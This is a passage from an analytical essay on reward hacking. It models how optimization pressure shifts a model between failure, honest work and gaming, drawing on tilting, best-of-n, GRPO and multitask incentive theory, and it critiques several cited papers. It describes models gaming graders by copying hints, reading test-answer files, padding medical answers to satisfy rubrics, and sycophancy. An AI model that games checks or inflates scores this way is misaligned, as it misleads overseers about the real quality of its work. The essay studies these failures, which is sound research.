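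Gaming rises while it mainly replaces failures, peaks at 56% at about β = 3.2, and then falls as honest work replaces it. An experimenter who compared only β = 0 with β = 10 would find gaming rates of 30% and 29% and might conclude that pressure has no effect on gaming.

A behaviour's share can stay above its starting level long after it starts to fall. Liu (2026) points out in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* that the share is above its starting level when the behaviour's score exceeds (1/β) log Z(β), a lower threshold than the current average. In the second example, gaming starts to fall at β = 3.2 but does not drop below 30% until about β = 9.7.

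Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, uses the covariance identity to argue that stronger optimization leads to more trouble. The paper considers a set of "hard" contexts in which human feedback is biased, and tilts the distribution of contexts by a score learned from that feedback. It correctly states that the hard contexts gain probability as long as membership in the set has a positive covariance with the score. But a model in training does not usually choose its prompts, so the result bears on gaming only if we replace contexts with outputs, as above. Gaikwad also asserts, without proof, that the covariance is positive whenever the score inherits the bias. A biased score can instead underrate the hard cases, which would then lose probability. Even a positive covariance at the start guarantees a rise only for small β, as the second example shows. The paper describes simulations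 that could test the claim but reports no results from them.

The rule also must be applied prompt by prompt, because the KL-penalized objective gives each prompt its own tilted policy. Suppose half the tasks are easy, and the model always solves them honestly for a score of 1. On the other half, it fails 80% of the time for a score of 0 and games 20% of the time for a score of 0.5. The average score on the hard tasks is only 0.1, so gaming is above average there and rises from 20% to 97% at β = 10. Comparing gaming with the average across all tasks, 0.55, would wrongly predict a decline. To predict whether gaming will rise or fall, developers should therefore compare gamed and other outputs on the same prompt.

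### Rare exploits

The exponential makes rarity a weak defence. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, study a model that produces bad outputs with a small probability ε, while the automatic judge overrates them by a margin γ above good ones. Under tilting, bad outputs make up half of the total when

β = (1/γ) × log((1 − ε)/ε).

With a margin of one point, the pressure needed to bring out the exploit is 6.9 if one output in a thousand is bad and 13.8 if one in a million is. The exploit is a thousand times rarer in the second case, but the pressure needed only doubles.

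Rarity does make an exploit hard to find beforehand. A sample of 500 outputs has a 61% chance of missing an exploit that appears in one output in a thousand. In experiments on clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Dandapanthula and colleagues found that reward hacking persisted when they corrected the judge with labelled samples from the starting model. It decreased when they instead used samples chosen to cover the outputs that optimization might favour.

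Simulations of tilting can also miss rare exploits. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilted policy by drawing 8,192 responses to each prompt and reweighting them. This is a sensible way to study common behaviours, but more than 99% of samples this size would not contain an exploit that occurs once in a million responses, and reweighting cannot add a response that was never drawn.

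### Training time in the role of pressure

Tilting describes the end point of training with a given penalty. Under idealized conditions it also describes the route. Suppose the model makes a single choice among outputs and stores a number θ(x), called a logit, for each of them, with π(x) proportional to exp(θ(x)). Ordinary gradient ascent on the average score raises each logit at the rate

π(x) × (P(x) − P̄).

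Natural gradient ascent measures step size by the change in the policy rather than in the logits. This removes the factor π(x), so each logit rises at the rate P(x) − P̄.

*When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) proves a lemma that turns rates for logits into rates for probabilities: the logarithm of π(x) grows at the rate of its own logit minus the average rate over all outputs. Here the average rate is zero, so

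dπ(x)/dt = π(x) × (P(x) − P̄).

This is the equation for the tilted policy with training time t in place of β. Since both start from π₀, the policy after training for a time t is exactly the policy tilted with β = t. We can therefore read the tables above as a training run, with gaming at 6% at time 5 and 91% at time 30.

Training in separate steps gives the same result. The update in *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) multiplies each action's probability by exp(step size × action value), then rescales so the probabilities sum to 1. For a single choice, the action value is P(x), so β is the sum of the step sizes so far. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects this rule to the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory, in which a type's share of the population grows while it is fitter than average.

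A policy trained with a KL penalty in the objective also follows the same route. If the penalty corresponds to a pressure of β, the policy at time t is the one tilted by β(1 − exp(−t/β)), which is close to t early on and levels off at β. Gao and colleagues observed that a KL penalty acts much like early stopping, and in this ideal case the two are exactly equivalent.

There is some evidence that real language models also shift between behaviours they already have. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small model to follow one of two patterns at random. In one pattern, the model answered questions labelled A correctly and refused those labelled B, and in the other it did the reverse. The questions were the same under both labels. Reinforcement learning on A alone raised the first pattern's share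 from about half to nearly all. Accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A and fell from 40% to zero on B. They built the two patterns in deliberately, so the result shows that this kind of selection can happen but not how often it happens in ordinary training.

### When gaming rises throughout

The weight exp(βP(x)) depends on an output only through its score, so tilting multiplies the probabilities of equally scored outputs by the same factor. Tilting therefore changes how often the model reaches each score, but not the mix of behaviours at a given score. The same is true of best-of-n if it breaks ties at random, because it also selects only by score.

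Let g(s) be the fraction of the starting model's outputs with score s that are gamed. This function stays fixed as pressure changes, so the rate of gaming at any pressure is the average of g over the scores the policy gets at that pressure. If g never falls as s rises, the rate of gaming never falls as pressure rises.

The proof for tilting uses two independent draws from the policy, with scores s and s′. If g never falls as the score rises, the product (g(s) − g(s′)) × (s − s′) is never negative. Its average is twice the covariance between gaming and score, so the covariance cannot be negative either. For best-of-n, the probability that the winning score is at most s is F(s)ⁿ, where F(s) is the probability that a single draw scores at most s. F(s)ⁿ falls as n grows, so the winner's score shifts upwards and the average of g cannot fall.

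The condition is also necessary if the conclusion has to hold for every starting distribution of scores. Suppose gaming is more common at a score of 0.8 than at 1. If a model's outputs start with only those two scores, pressure will shift them from 0.8 to 1, and gaming will fall. The second example fails the condition in this way, since all outputs with a score of 0.8 are gamed and none with a score of 1 are.

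Graders that only pass or fail an output always meet the condition. A failed output never counts as gamed, so g is zero for a fail. For a pass, g is fixed at the share of the starting model's passing outputs that are gamed. More pressure raises the rate of gaming towards that share but never above it. If the starting model passes half its tasks, and a tenth of those passes are gamed, the rate of gaming rises from 5% to at most 10%.

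*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares exact tilting with a variant of best-of-n in which the number of draws is random. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and both methods reach the same average score, the variant's KL divergence exceeds that of exact tilting by at most 0.007.

### Gaming and honest work in the same output

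So far we have treated each output as a failure, honest work or gaming. A program can also mix honest work and gaming, for example by combining a working parser with a few stored answers. We can describe an output by a pair (h, w), where h is the amount of gaming and w is the amount of honest work, and use the join and meet defined earlier.

The counterpart of a supermodular payoff is a log-supermodular policy. A policy π is log-supermodular if, for any two outputs x and y,

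π(x ∨ y) × π(x ∧ y) ≥ π(x) × π(y).

Roughly, the model tends to do a lot of both activities or little of both. By the FKG inequality (Fortuin, Kasteleyn and Ginibre, 1971), any two quantities that never fall as h or w rises have a covariance of at least zero under such a distribution.

Suppose the starting policy is log-supermodular, and the proxy score P is supermodular and never falls as h or w rises. The logarithm of the tilted policy is log π₀ + βP minus a constant, which is a sum of supermodular functions, so the tilted policy is log-supermodular at every positive β. The FKG inequality then implies that Cov(h, P) is never negative, so average gaming cannot fall as pressure rises. Neither can average honest work or the probability that gaming exceeds any given level.

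These are the conditions of Topkis's theorem in another form. If we define the penalty on an output as C(x) = −log π₀(x), which is larger for less probable outputs, the tilted policy's most probable output maximizes βP(x) − C(x). By Topkis's theorem, this output moves upwards with pressure, and by the FKG inequality, the averages do too. When outputs form a single ordered list, log-supermodularity holds automatically, just as supermodularity does for an agent that chooses only how much to game.

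The starting policy matters here even if gaming and honest work do not interact in the score. Suppose gaming always adds 0.3 to the score and honest work always adds 0.6. The starting model does neither 50% of the time, only games 30% of the time, only works honestly 19.9% of the time, and does both 0.1% of the time. Its policy is not log-supermodular, because it often does either one alone but rarely does both.

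| β | Gaming, from this start | Gaming, if the two were independent at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 32% | 44% |
| 10 | 15% | 90% |
| 20 | 67% | 99% |

In the middle column, gaming rises slightly, falls as honest work replaces gaming alone, and rises again once outputs that combine the two take over. The last column has the same scores and the same starting rates of gaming and honest work, but gaming rises steadily.

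The example also shows that a theorem by Khalaf and colleagues needs a further condition. They state that under tilting, best-of-n and similar methods, the average of any bounded true reward changes direction at most once. A quantity that is one for gamed outputs and zero for others is bounded, but its average changes direction twice here. The theorem does hold if the quantity itself changes direction at most once as the score rises.

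### Where real training departs from the ideal

Most language-model training is closer to ordinary gradient ascent than to the natural gradient, so the factor π(x) slows down rare behaviours. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient ascent still ends with the highest-scoring behaviours. They also proved that if two behaviours tie for the highest score, the one that starts out more common pulls further ahead, whereas tilting would keep their ratio fixed.

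The difference can be large. Their equations can be solved for the first three-behaviour example, in which gaming starts at 1% and has the highest score. Under ordinary gradient ascent, honest work passes 90% by a training time of 13, while gaming shrinks to 0.08%, although it scores above average throughout. Gaming overtakes honest work only at a time of about 7,000, compared with 18 under the natural gradient. So the above-average rule can fail for a rare exploit over most of a realistic training run, and a run may end with little gaming only because it stopped before gaming had time to grow.

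GRPO, a popular training method, samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Subtracting the average resembles the above-average rule, and for a single prompt the division changes the speed of training but not its direction. Liu calculated that an idealized version of GRPO stays very close to a tilted policy, with total probabilities differing by less than 0.0003 over the range tested. The calculation leaves out the network and treats the model as a set of strategies whose separate probabilities are adjusted by natural gradient.

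Results from an actual network look quite different. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small language model to replace a string of digits according to rules. The grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was wrong except for those two, so copying the hint passed. Before reinforcement learning, they fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% copied hints and 40% answers that would fail. Correct and copied answers earn the same reward, so tilting would preserve their ratio and end with roughly half of each. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of answers on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

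Ordinary gradient ascent on three separate behaviours amplifies a difference in shares but does not create one, so it would not explain this either unless the fine-tuned model already preferred copying. But the network's outputs share parameters, so an update that makes one answer more likely also changes the probability of others. Moya and colleagues show that gaming can increase relative to honest work if the changes that favour correct answers over failures favour gamed answers even more. They also identify a feedback loop in which gamed answers contribute more to the next update as their share of accepted answers grows. Copying a hint is probably also easier to learn than applying the rules, though the experiment does not separate these causes. Whatever the cause, the mix of behaviours at a given score did not stay fixed, so the ceiling on gaming under a pass-or-fail grader does not hold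 for real training.

Chance also matters because the equations average over all possible outputs, while a training step uses only a sample, and an exploit that never appears in the sample earns no reward. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) records 325 reinforcement-learning runs on coding tasks with known loopholes and notes the point at which a model gamed at least half of its attempts. Under tilting with the same scores, a model that games more at the start should reach that point sooner, but in these runs a model with a higher starting rate sometimes took much longer. The timing also varied with the order of the training tasks and between repeated runs with identical settings. Order would not matter if each prompt had its own policy, but what a real model learns on one task carries over to others.

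When an agent takes many steps, the score for one step can change during training because it depends on what the agent does later. The value of opening a file of test answers, for example, depends on whether the agent then copies them. At first it may rarely do so, and opening the file adds little to the expected score. Once training has made copying more common, opening the file becomes more valuable. The tilt formula still applies if we treat each complete sequence of steps as one output and the environment responds predictably, but training that adjusts the steps one at a time may change the policy differently.

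## What happens when effort is limited and only part of the job is scored?

A test suite can check whether a program works, but not whether it will be easy to change. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) describes a case in which a human's code and an agent's code both passed their tests. When an agent then made a further change to each, the version built on the human's code passed and the version built on the agent's code failed. The first agent need not have cheated, since it may only have put its effort into what the tests checked. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, counts under-investment in unmeasured quality as a kind of reward hacking and notes that it can occur without a malicious agent.

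Economists worked out the theory for human employees, whose employers can also measure only part of what they do.

### Paying teachers for test scores

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, start from a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which standardized tests leave out. (There was also plain cheating: in 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught having passed test answers to her geography classes.)

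Suppose a teacher puts effort t₁ into basic skills, which the tests measure, and t₂ into higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. The school pays α for each unit of measured skill, so α plays the part of optimization pressure. The teacher's personal cost is C(t₁, t₂). Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people do some work willingly, so the teacher does some of both even on a fixed wage. At the teacher's best choice, the marginal cost of each activity equals what it pays:

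C₁ = α and C₂ = 0,

where subscripts stand for derivatives. Differentiating both equations with respect to α gives

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂/(C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

The denominator is positive because the cost is strictly convex, so the sign depends only on C₁₂, which measures how more work on one activity changes the marginal cost of the other. If C₁₂ is positive, the activities are substitutes, and higher pay for test results reduces the teaching of higher-order thinking. If it is negative, they are complements, and higher pay for test results increases both.

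The table uses the cost ½t₁² + ½t₂² + kt₁t₂ − m(t₁ + t₂), with k = 0.5 and m = 3 for substitutes, and k = −0.5 and m = 1 for complements.

| Pay for basic skills (α) | Effort on basic skills, either case | Effort on higher-order thinking, substitutes | Effort on higher-order thinking, complements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.33 | 1.33 | 2.67 |
| 2 | 4.67 | 0.67 | 3.33 |

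I chose the numbers so that measured effort is the same in both cases.

 A school that looked only at test results could not tell whether it was gaining or losing the rest.

The school should therefore set its pay with the unmeasured activity in mind. If the teacher does not mind risk, the best rate is

α = B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂,

where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more unit of each kind of teaching. If both are worth 2, the best rate in the example is 1 for substitutes and 3 for complements. With strong enough substitution it can be zero or even negative.

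Holmstrom and Milgrom also treat the extreme case in which the agent cares only about total effort, not how it is divided among activities. Any bonus for the measured activity then leads the agent to put all effort into it. In their example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time but not the contractor's attention to detail. If the job is worthless without attention to detail, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for punctuality, which in the terms used here means zero optimization pressure.

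A measure can also misdirect effort even when an agent's activities do not compete with each other. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that contracts that pay for something other than the employer's objective generally fail to give ideal incentives, even when the worker is indifferent to risk. How well such contracts work depends on how the measure relates to the objective.

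In a small example of this kind, a worker handles two equally common types of customer complaint. A unit of effort is always worth 1 to the employer, but it raises the customer's rating by 2 for one type and by nothing for the other. On average, effort raises the rating by exactly what it is worth. If the employer pays b per rating point and effort e costs ½e², the worker puts 2b into each complaint of the first type and nothing into the rest. The average value minus the cost of effort is b − b². It peaks at 0.25 when b = 0.5, half of what the ideal effort would achieve, and falls to zero at b = 1. Raising b above 0.5 does harm through too much effort on the rated complaints, not by diverting effort from the unrated ones, which receive none at any level of pay.

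### A fixed budget and many kinds of quality

Wang and Huang apply the multitask model to AI agents. They assume that quality has several dimensions, that the evaluation has fewer, and that the agent responds to the evaluation and cannot spend more than a total effort budget B. Effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality qᵢ = gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The true value is the sum of wᵢqᵢ, where wᵢ is how much the designers care about dimension i.

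The agent behaves as if it maximized a similar sum with different weights, which Wang and Huang call effective weights:

- λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for a scored dimension
- (1 − λ)wᵢ for an unscored one.

Here rᵢ is the evaluation's weight on dimension i, and λ, between zero and one, is how far the agent's behaviour is driven by the evaluation rather than by the designers' aims it has internalized. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) uses a similar set-up. Its agent divides fixed capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that earns a proxy score, and cares about both the score and its firm's expected profit.

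Dividing every weight by 1 − λ does not change the agent's best choice. The agent therefore maximizes U + βP, where U is the true value, P is the sum of rᵢqᵢ over the scored dimensions, and β = λ/(1 − λ). This is the ideal agent analysed earlier, for which the only downside of gaming is the loss of true value.

The main step in Wang and Huang's argument is a lemma about how effort shifts when the weights change. If each weight is multiplied by its own factor, and the factors are not all equal, the agent puts less effort into the dimension with the smallest factor, provided every dimension receives some effort. At the best allocation, weight × marginal product has the same value, μ, on every dimension, since otherwise the agent could gain by moving effort. If effort on the dimension with the smallest factor did not fall, its marginal product would not rise, so μ would be multiplied by at most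 that factor. Every other weight is multiplied by at least that factor, so no other marginal product could rise and no other effort could fall. Effort would have to increase wherever the factor was larger, so total effort would exceed the budget, which is impossible.

Wang and Huang use the lemma to compare the agent with an ideal one that has the true weights wᵢ. The agent's effective weight is 1 − λ times the true weight in every unscored dimension and a larger multiple of it in every scored dimension, so the agent puts less effort than the ideal one into each unscored dimension.

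The effect of rising pressure follows from the same lemma, although the paper does not derive it. In the form U + βP, the weight on an unscored dimension stays at wᵢ as β rises, while the weight on a scored one, wᵢ + βrᵢ, grows. The unscored weights are therefore always scaled by the smallest factor, so effort on each unscored dimension falls as β, and hence λ, rises. This result does not require a lattice of options or a particular production function.

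For example, suppose three dimensions matter equally (wᵢ = 1), quality is the square root of effort, and the effort budget is 3. The evaluation scores only the first dimension, with a weight of 1. Effort on each dimension is then proportional to the square of its effective weight.

| λ | β | Effort on the scored dimension | Effort on each unscored dimension | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
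| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 1.41 | 0.79 | 1.19 | 2.97 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 2.83 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 2.67 | 0.17 | 1.63 | 2.45 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 2.94 | 0.03 | 1.71 | 2.06 |

True value falls throughout. It could not have risen, because the adding-up proof shows that what the ideal agent gives up by its choice never decreases as β rises, and here it gives up true value.

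This conclusion follows from the model's assumption that an agent with λ = 0 spends its whole budget exactly as the designers would like. An evaluation can only make such an agent worse, so nobody would train it. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, by contrast, pay also increases the total amount of work, which is why a school might want to offer it. The fall in effort on unscored dimensions is a more robust result, because it depends on the shared budget and not on how good the agent was at the start.

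Even this claim is about effort rather than quality. Wang and Huang allow that effort on a scored dimension may also improve an unscored one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. They argue that this weakens the distortion without removing it. But if coherence comes entirely from the reasoning that the evaluation rewards, more pressure will improve coherence even though it is unscored.

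### Predicting which qualities will suffer

To predict where an agent will put too much or too little effort, Wang and Huang divide its effective weight on each dimension by the true weight. The result is their distortion index:

Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + 1 − λ

for scored dimensions, and 1 − λ for unscored ones. Designers could estimate it before deployment. They can find rᵢ by differentiating a reward model, or by editing outputs and recording how the score changes, and can ask experts for wᵢ. To rank the dimensions they do not even need λ, because the order depends only on rᵢ/wᵢ. If human raters reward pleasing answers more than their true worth, relative to accurate ones, the index is higher for pleasing the user, and the model predicts sycophancy.

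Wang and Huang go further and state that, when all dimensions have the same production function, a scored dimension gets more than its ideal effort if its index is above 1 and less if it is below 1. The three-dimension example contradicts this. If the evaluation gives the first dimension a weight of 0.9 and λ is 0.5, the indices are 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5. The first dimension's index is below 1, but it gets 1.93 units of effort, almost twice the ideal, because the other two have even lower indices. In this case, the dividing line between too little and too much effort is about 0.68. The lemma does guarantee that the dimension with the lowest index gets too little effort, and the same argument in reverse guarantees that the one with the highest gets too much. Whether a dimension in between gets too much or too little depends on the whole set of weights.

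Training against rubrics gives some evidence on whether reward weights predict the direction in which a model's behaviour is distorted. A rubric is a checklist that a second model, the judge, applies to each answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a language model on medical questions this way. In the rubrics they analysed, 90.2% of the weight went to things an answer should contain and 8.6% to errors or content it should avoid.

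Three frontier models compared the original model's answers with its answers after training with an accurate judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but the original's on 78.4% without it. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. These changes are in the directions one would expect from the weights, although Mahmoud and colleagues caution that their analysis of the rubrics is correlational.

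*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) comes closer to a causal test. It first measured how edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. As these results suggest, training raised a small model's rubric score from 26.6 to 32.1, while its score on physicians' criteria outside the reward fell from 54.1 to 26.0. Asked about a baby with a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case.

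The researchers then kept the wording of every criterion but rewarded a group of criteria only if the answer met all of them. Under a plain sum, an answer can make up for a missed emergency referral with easy points elsewhere. Under the grouped reward, meeting one criterion is worth more when the answer is likely to meet the others, which makes the criteria complements. The score on the physicians' criteria rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss, and the rubric score was also slightly higher, at 33.8. Weighting the criteria differently did not help.

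The trained answers were about four times as long as the original ones, so these experiments did not literally have a fixed budget. Some of the conflict arose because extra material in the answers made the important advice harder to find. The reward's incentives also do not explain every case. In creative and other writing tasks, the reward also favored added material, but the unscored measure of quality rose by 16.0 points, and *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* does not settle why.

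### Does scoring more of the job help?

Wang and Huang claim that distortion must grow as agents get more tools. They assume that each tool adds a dimension of quality, and that a fixed fraction of the pairs of tools each add another, such as whether the agent correctly passes the output of one tool to the other. If every pair counts, 10 tools create at least 55 dimensions and 100 tools create at least 5,050. An evaluation team that can cover five dimensions per tool would then score at most 91% of the dimensions with 10 tools, and at most 10% with 100. Unless spending on evaluation grows as fast as the square of the number of tools, the share of dimensions it covers approaches zero.

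This much follows from the assumptions. Wang and Huang then conclude that distortion eventually exceeds that of any system with better coverage, citing "the monotonicity of distortion" from their first proposition. But that proposition compares the agent with an ideal one at a single level of coverage and does not compare different levels.

More coverage can also lower the true value. In the example of three equally valued dimensions, with λ = 0.5, scoring only the first, with a weight of 1, leads to efforts of 2, 0.5 and 0.5 and a true value of 2.83 out of a possible 3. If the evaluation also scores the second dimension, with a weight of 9, the efforts become 0.11, 2.86 and 0.03, and the true value drops to 2.20. Coverage has doubled, but the second dimension is weighted so heavily that the agent puts little effort into the other two.

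The loss does not grow steadily as coverage falls, even when the evaluation gives every scored dimension its true weight and none is badly chosen like the weight of 9. If a fraction f of many equally valued dimensions is scored and λ is still 0.5, the agent achieves (1 + f)/√(1 + 3f) of the ideal value. The middle column of the table shows the resulting loss.

| Share of dimensions scored | Loss, if each scored dimension has its true weight | Loss, if the total weight of the score stays fixed |
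|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 0% |
| Two thirds | 3.8% | 5.7% |
| One third | 5.7% | 18% |
| One tenth | 3.5% | 45% |
| One hundredth | 0.5% | 80% |

The loss is greatest when a third of the dimensions are scored. Below that, the score covers so little of the job that it hardly distracts an agent that would otherwise do the job well. In the last column, the evaluation's total weight always equals the total true weight, so each scored dimension counts more when fewer are scored. Distortion then grows as coverage shrinks, as Wang and Huang claim. This weighting may be closer to practice, because designers often scale a reward to a fixed range however few things it covers. But the claim about tools depends on this extra assumption about how evaluators set their weights.

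The lemma gives a narrower result that holds for any weights. If designers start scoring one more dimension and leave all other weights alone, the agent puts less effort into every other dimension, including those that remain unscored. This happens even when the new score improves the job as a whole.

One objection to the tool argument is that a single judge could assess the agent's whole performance without listing every dimension. Wang and Huang reply that a judge who returns one number supplies only one dimension of feedback, whatever it took into account. But distortion in their model depends on the weights, not on how many numbers the judge returns. If the single number adds up all the qualities with their true weights, the effective weights are λwᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ = wᵢ, and the agent does exactly what the designers want. The stated assumptions allow such a score because they place no restriction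 on its form. The proof that distortion is inevitable covers only evaluations that give some dimensions no weight. A real judge will get some weights wrong and cause some distortion, but nothing in the model implies that its errors must grow with the number of tools. Wang and Huang suggest testing the prediction by giving one model tool sets of different sizes and measuring unscored quality, but leave the experiment for future work.

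They also claim that better coverage and better internalized preferences (a lower λ) are complements. They support this with an intuition rather than a proof, and the inequality they write down has the wrong sign, which would make the two substitutes. When every scored dimension has its true weight, the two can be either substitutes or complements. Extending coverage from two thirds of the dimensions to all of them removes a loss of 3.8% when λ is 0.5, but only 0.5% when λ is 0.2, because an agent with good preferences needs full coverage less. Extending it from a tenth to a third increases the loss by 2.2 percentage points when λ is 0.5 and by 0.3 when λ is 0.2. Better preferences make extra coverage less harmful over that range, so the two are complements there.

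### Does a larger budget lead to more neglect?

In Wang and Huang's model, a more capable agent is one with a larger budget. To spend it, the agent must accept a lower marginal return, and since this return is the same on every dimension, effort rises on all of them. Every quality therefore improves, whether or not it is scored, and so does the true value. This result leaves aside their conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would start to degrade the evaluation itself.

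The division of effort may change or stay the same as the budget grows. If quality is a power of effort, such as its square root, the shares do not depend on the budget. In the example with λ = 0.5 and one scored dimension, that dimension gets two thirds of the effort whether the budget is 3 or 3,000.

With other production functions, the scored dimension's share of effort can fall or rise as the budget grows. If quality is log(1 + e), the share falls from 67% at a budget of 3 to 56% at a budget of 9, because returns on the scored dimension diminish quickly and the agent moves effort to the unscored ones. If quality is √e + ½e, the share rises from 87% to 92% over the same budgets. Returns on the scored dimension then stay above a fixed level, and effort on each unscored dimension stays below 1 however large the budget becomes.

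Ananthakrishnan and Jagadeesan (2026), in *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems*, reach a related result in a model where the budget is the computation an agent may use while answering. The designer chooses the reward function, but there are limits on how finely it can distinguish between outputs. A larger budget lets the designer obtain more of any mix of characteristics that some available reward function could already produce, but it does not make new mixes possible.

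## When does more pressure make the real outcome worse?

Gaming and true value can rise together, so predicting gaming is not enough to predict true value. Under best-of-n, true value depends on a single curve.

Rank all the outputs of the starting model by proxy score, breaking ties at random. Let x be an output's position in this ranking, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, and let r(x) be the average true value of outputs at position x. Best-of-n selects only by score, so r stays the same as n grows. The best of n outputs is at or below position x with probability xⁿ, so its position has density nxⁿ⁻¹. Average true value is therefore

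f(n) = ∫ nxⁿ⁻¹ r(x) dx,

where the integral runs from 0 to 1.

Every position has the same weight at n = 1, but at n = 100 the winner comes from the top 5% of the ranking more than 99% of the time, so the values of r below that hardly affect f(n). In the first compiler example, r is 43% up to position 0.98 and zero above it, so f(n) = 0.43 × 0.98ⁿ.

### Four patterns

Khalaf and colleagues describe four ways true value can respond to pressure: monotonic improvement, reward hacking (a rise followed by a fall), reward grokking (a fall followed by a rise) and immediate decline. Simple choices of r produce all four.

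| Pattern | r(x) | n = 1 | n = 3 | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady improvement | x | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Rise then fall | 1 between 0.5 and 0.9, otherwise 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.00 |
| Fall then rise | 0 between 0.5 and 0.9, otherwise 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
| Immediate decline | 1 − x | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

Khalaf and colleagues propose to tell the patterns apart by the slope of r at its two ends. If r slopes upwards at the bottom of the ranking and downwards at the top, for example, true value should rise and then fall. The slope at the top determines what happens when n is very large, but best-of-n starts from a random draw, which gives the bottom no special weight, so the slope there does not determine what happens first. Suppose r climbs from 0 to 1 over the lowest tenth of the ranking and then falls linearly back to 0 at the top. Under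 their rule, true value should rise first, but it drops at once, from 0.50 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 2 and 0.28 at n = 3.

### Can true value turn more than once?

In the earlier tilting example, gaming changed direction twice, which contradicts Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the average of any bounded true reward changes direction at most once. If the theorem were correct, the four patterns would cover every case.

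For best-of-n, a counterexample needs only four steps. Let r be 0 up to position 0.5, 1 from there to 0.9, 0 from there to 0.999, and 1 above that. Average true value is then

f(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is 0.40 at n = 1, 0.61 at n = 3, 0.05 at n = 50 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. True value peaks at n = 3, reaches its lowest point at n = 45 and then climbs towards 1.

The proof misapplies a theorem by the mathematician Samuel Karlin. The theorem concerns the average of a fixed function h(x), with weights that depend on a parameter n. If the weights are totally positive, which is a strong way of requiring that higher n favours higher x, the average changes sign no more often as n rises than h does as x rises. If both change sign equally often, they do so in the same order. Mathematicians call this the variation-diminishing property.

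For best-of-n, the derivative of true value is

f′(n) = ∫ r(x) (1/n + ln x) nxⁿ⁻¹ dx.

Khalaf and colleagues treat r(x)(1/n + ln x) as the function h. Since r is never negative, this product changes sign at most once, from negative to positive, and they conclude from Karlin's theorem that f′ does too. The theorem does not apply, because the product depends on n. It changes sign at x = 0.37 when n = 1 and at x = 0.98 when n = 50, so each n has a different h.

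The argument would also rule out the pattern that the theorem was meant to explain, in which true value rises and later falls. Because the order of the signs must match, f′ could go only from negative to positive, so true value could rise after a fall but could not fall after a rise.

Khalaf and colleagues repeated the claim of at most one extremum in their NeurIPS 2025 slides. The claim matters in practice because their tuning method, HedgeTune, looks for the best n by solving f′(n) = 0. In the counterexample, this equation has one solution near the peak at n = 3 and another near the low point at n = 45, but n = 1,000 does slightly better than even the peak.

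### A version that holds

The argument works if we write the derivative differently. Integrating by parts gives f(n) = r(1) − ∫ xⁿ r′(x) dx. Differentiating with respect to n then gives

f′(n) = ∫ xⁿ |ln x| r′(x) dx.

Only the weight xⁿ now depends on n. The remaining factor, |ln x| r′(x), is a fixed function with the same sign as r′(x), and the weights xⁿ are totally positive, so Karlin's theorem applies. As n increases, true value therefore switches between rising and falling no more often than r does. If it switches equally often, its rises and falls come in the same order as those of r.

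When r turns only once, the proof needs no theorem. Suppose r rises up to position c and falls beyond it. Dividing f′(n) by cⁿ does not change its sign, and the weight on the slope at x becomes (x/c)ⁿ. As n grows, this weight shrinks for x below c, where the slopes are positive, and grows for x above c, where they are negative. So f′(n)/cⁿ can only fall, and once true value starts to decline, it never recovers.

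For a curve made of steps, each jump takes the place of a slope. In the counterexample,

f′(n) = 0.693 × 0.5ⁿ − 0.105 × 0.9ⁿ + 0.001 × 0.999ⁿ.

The first term is largest at small n, the second at moderate n and the third at large n, which gives two turning points.

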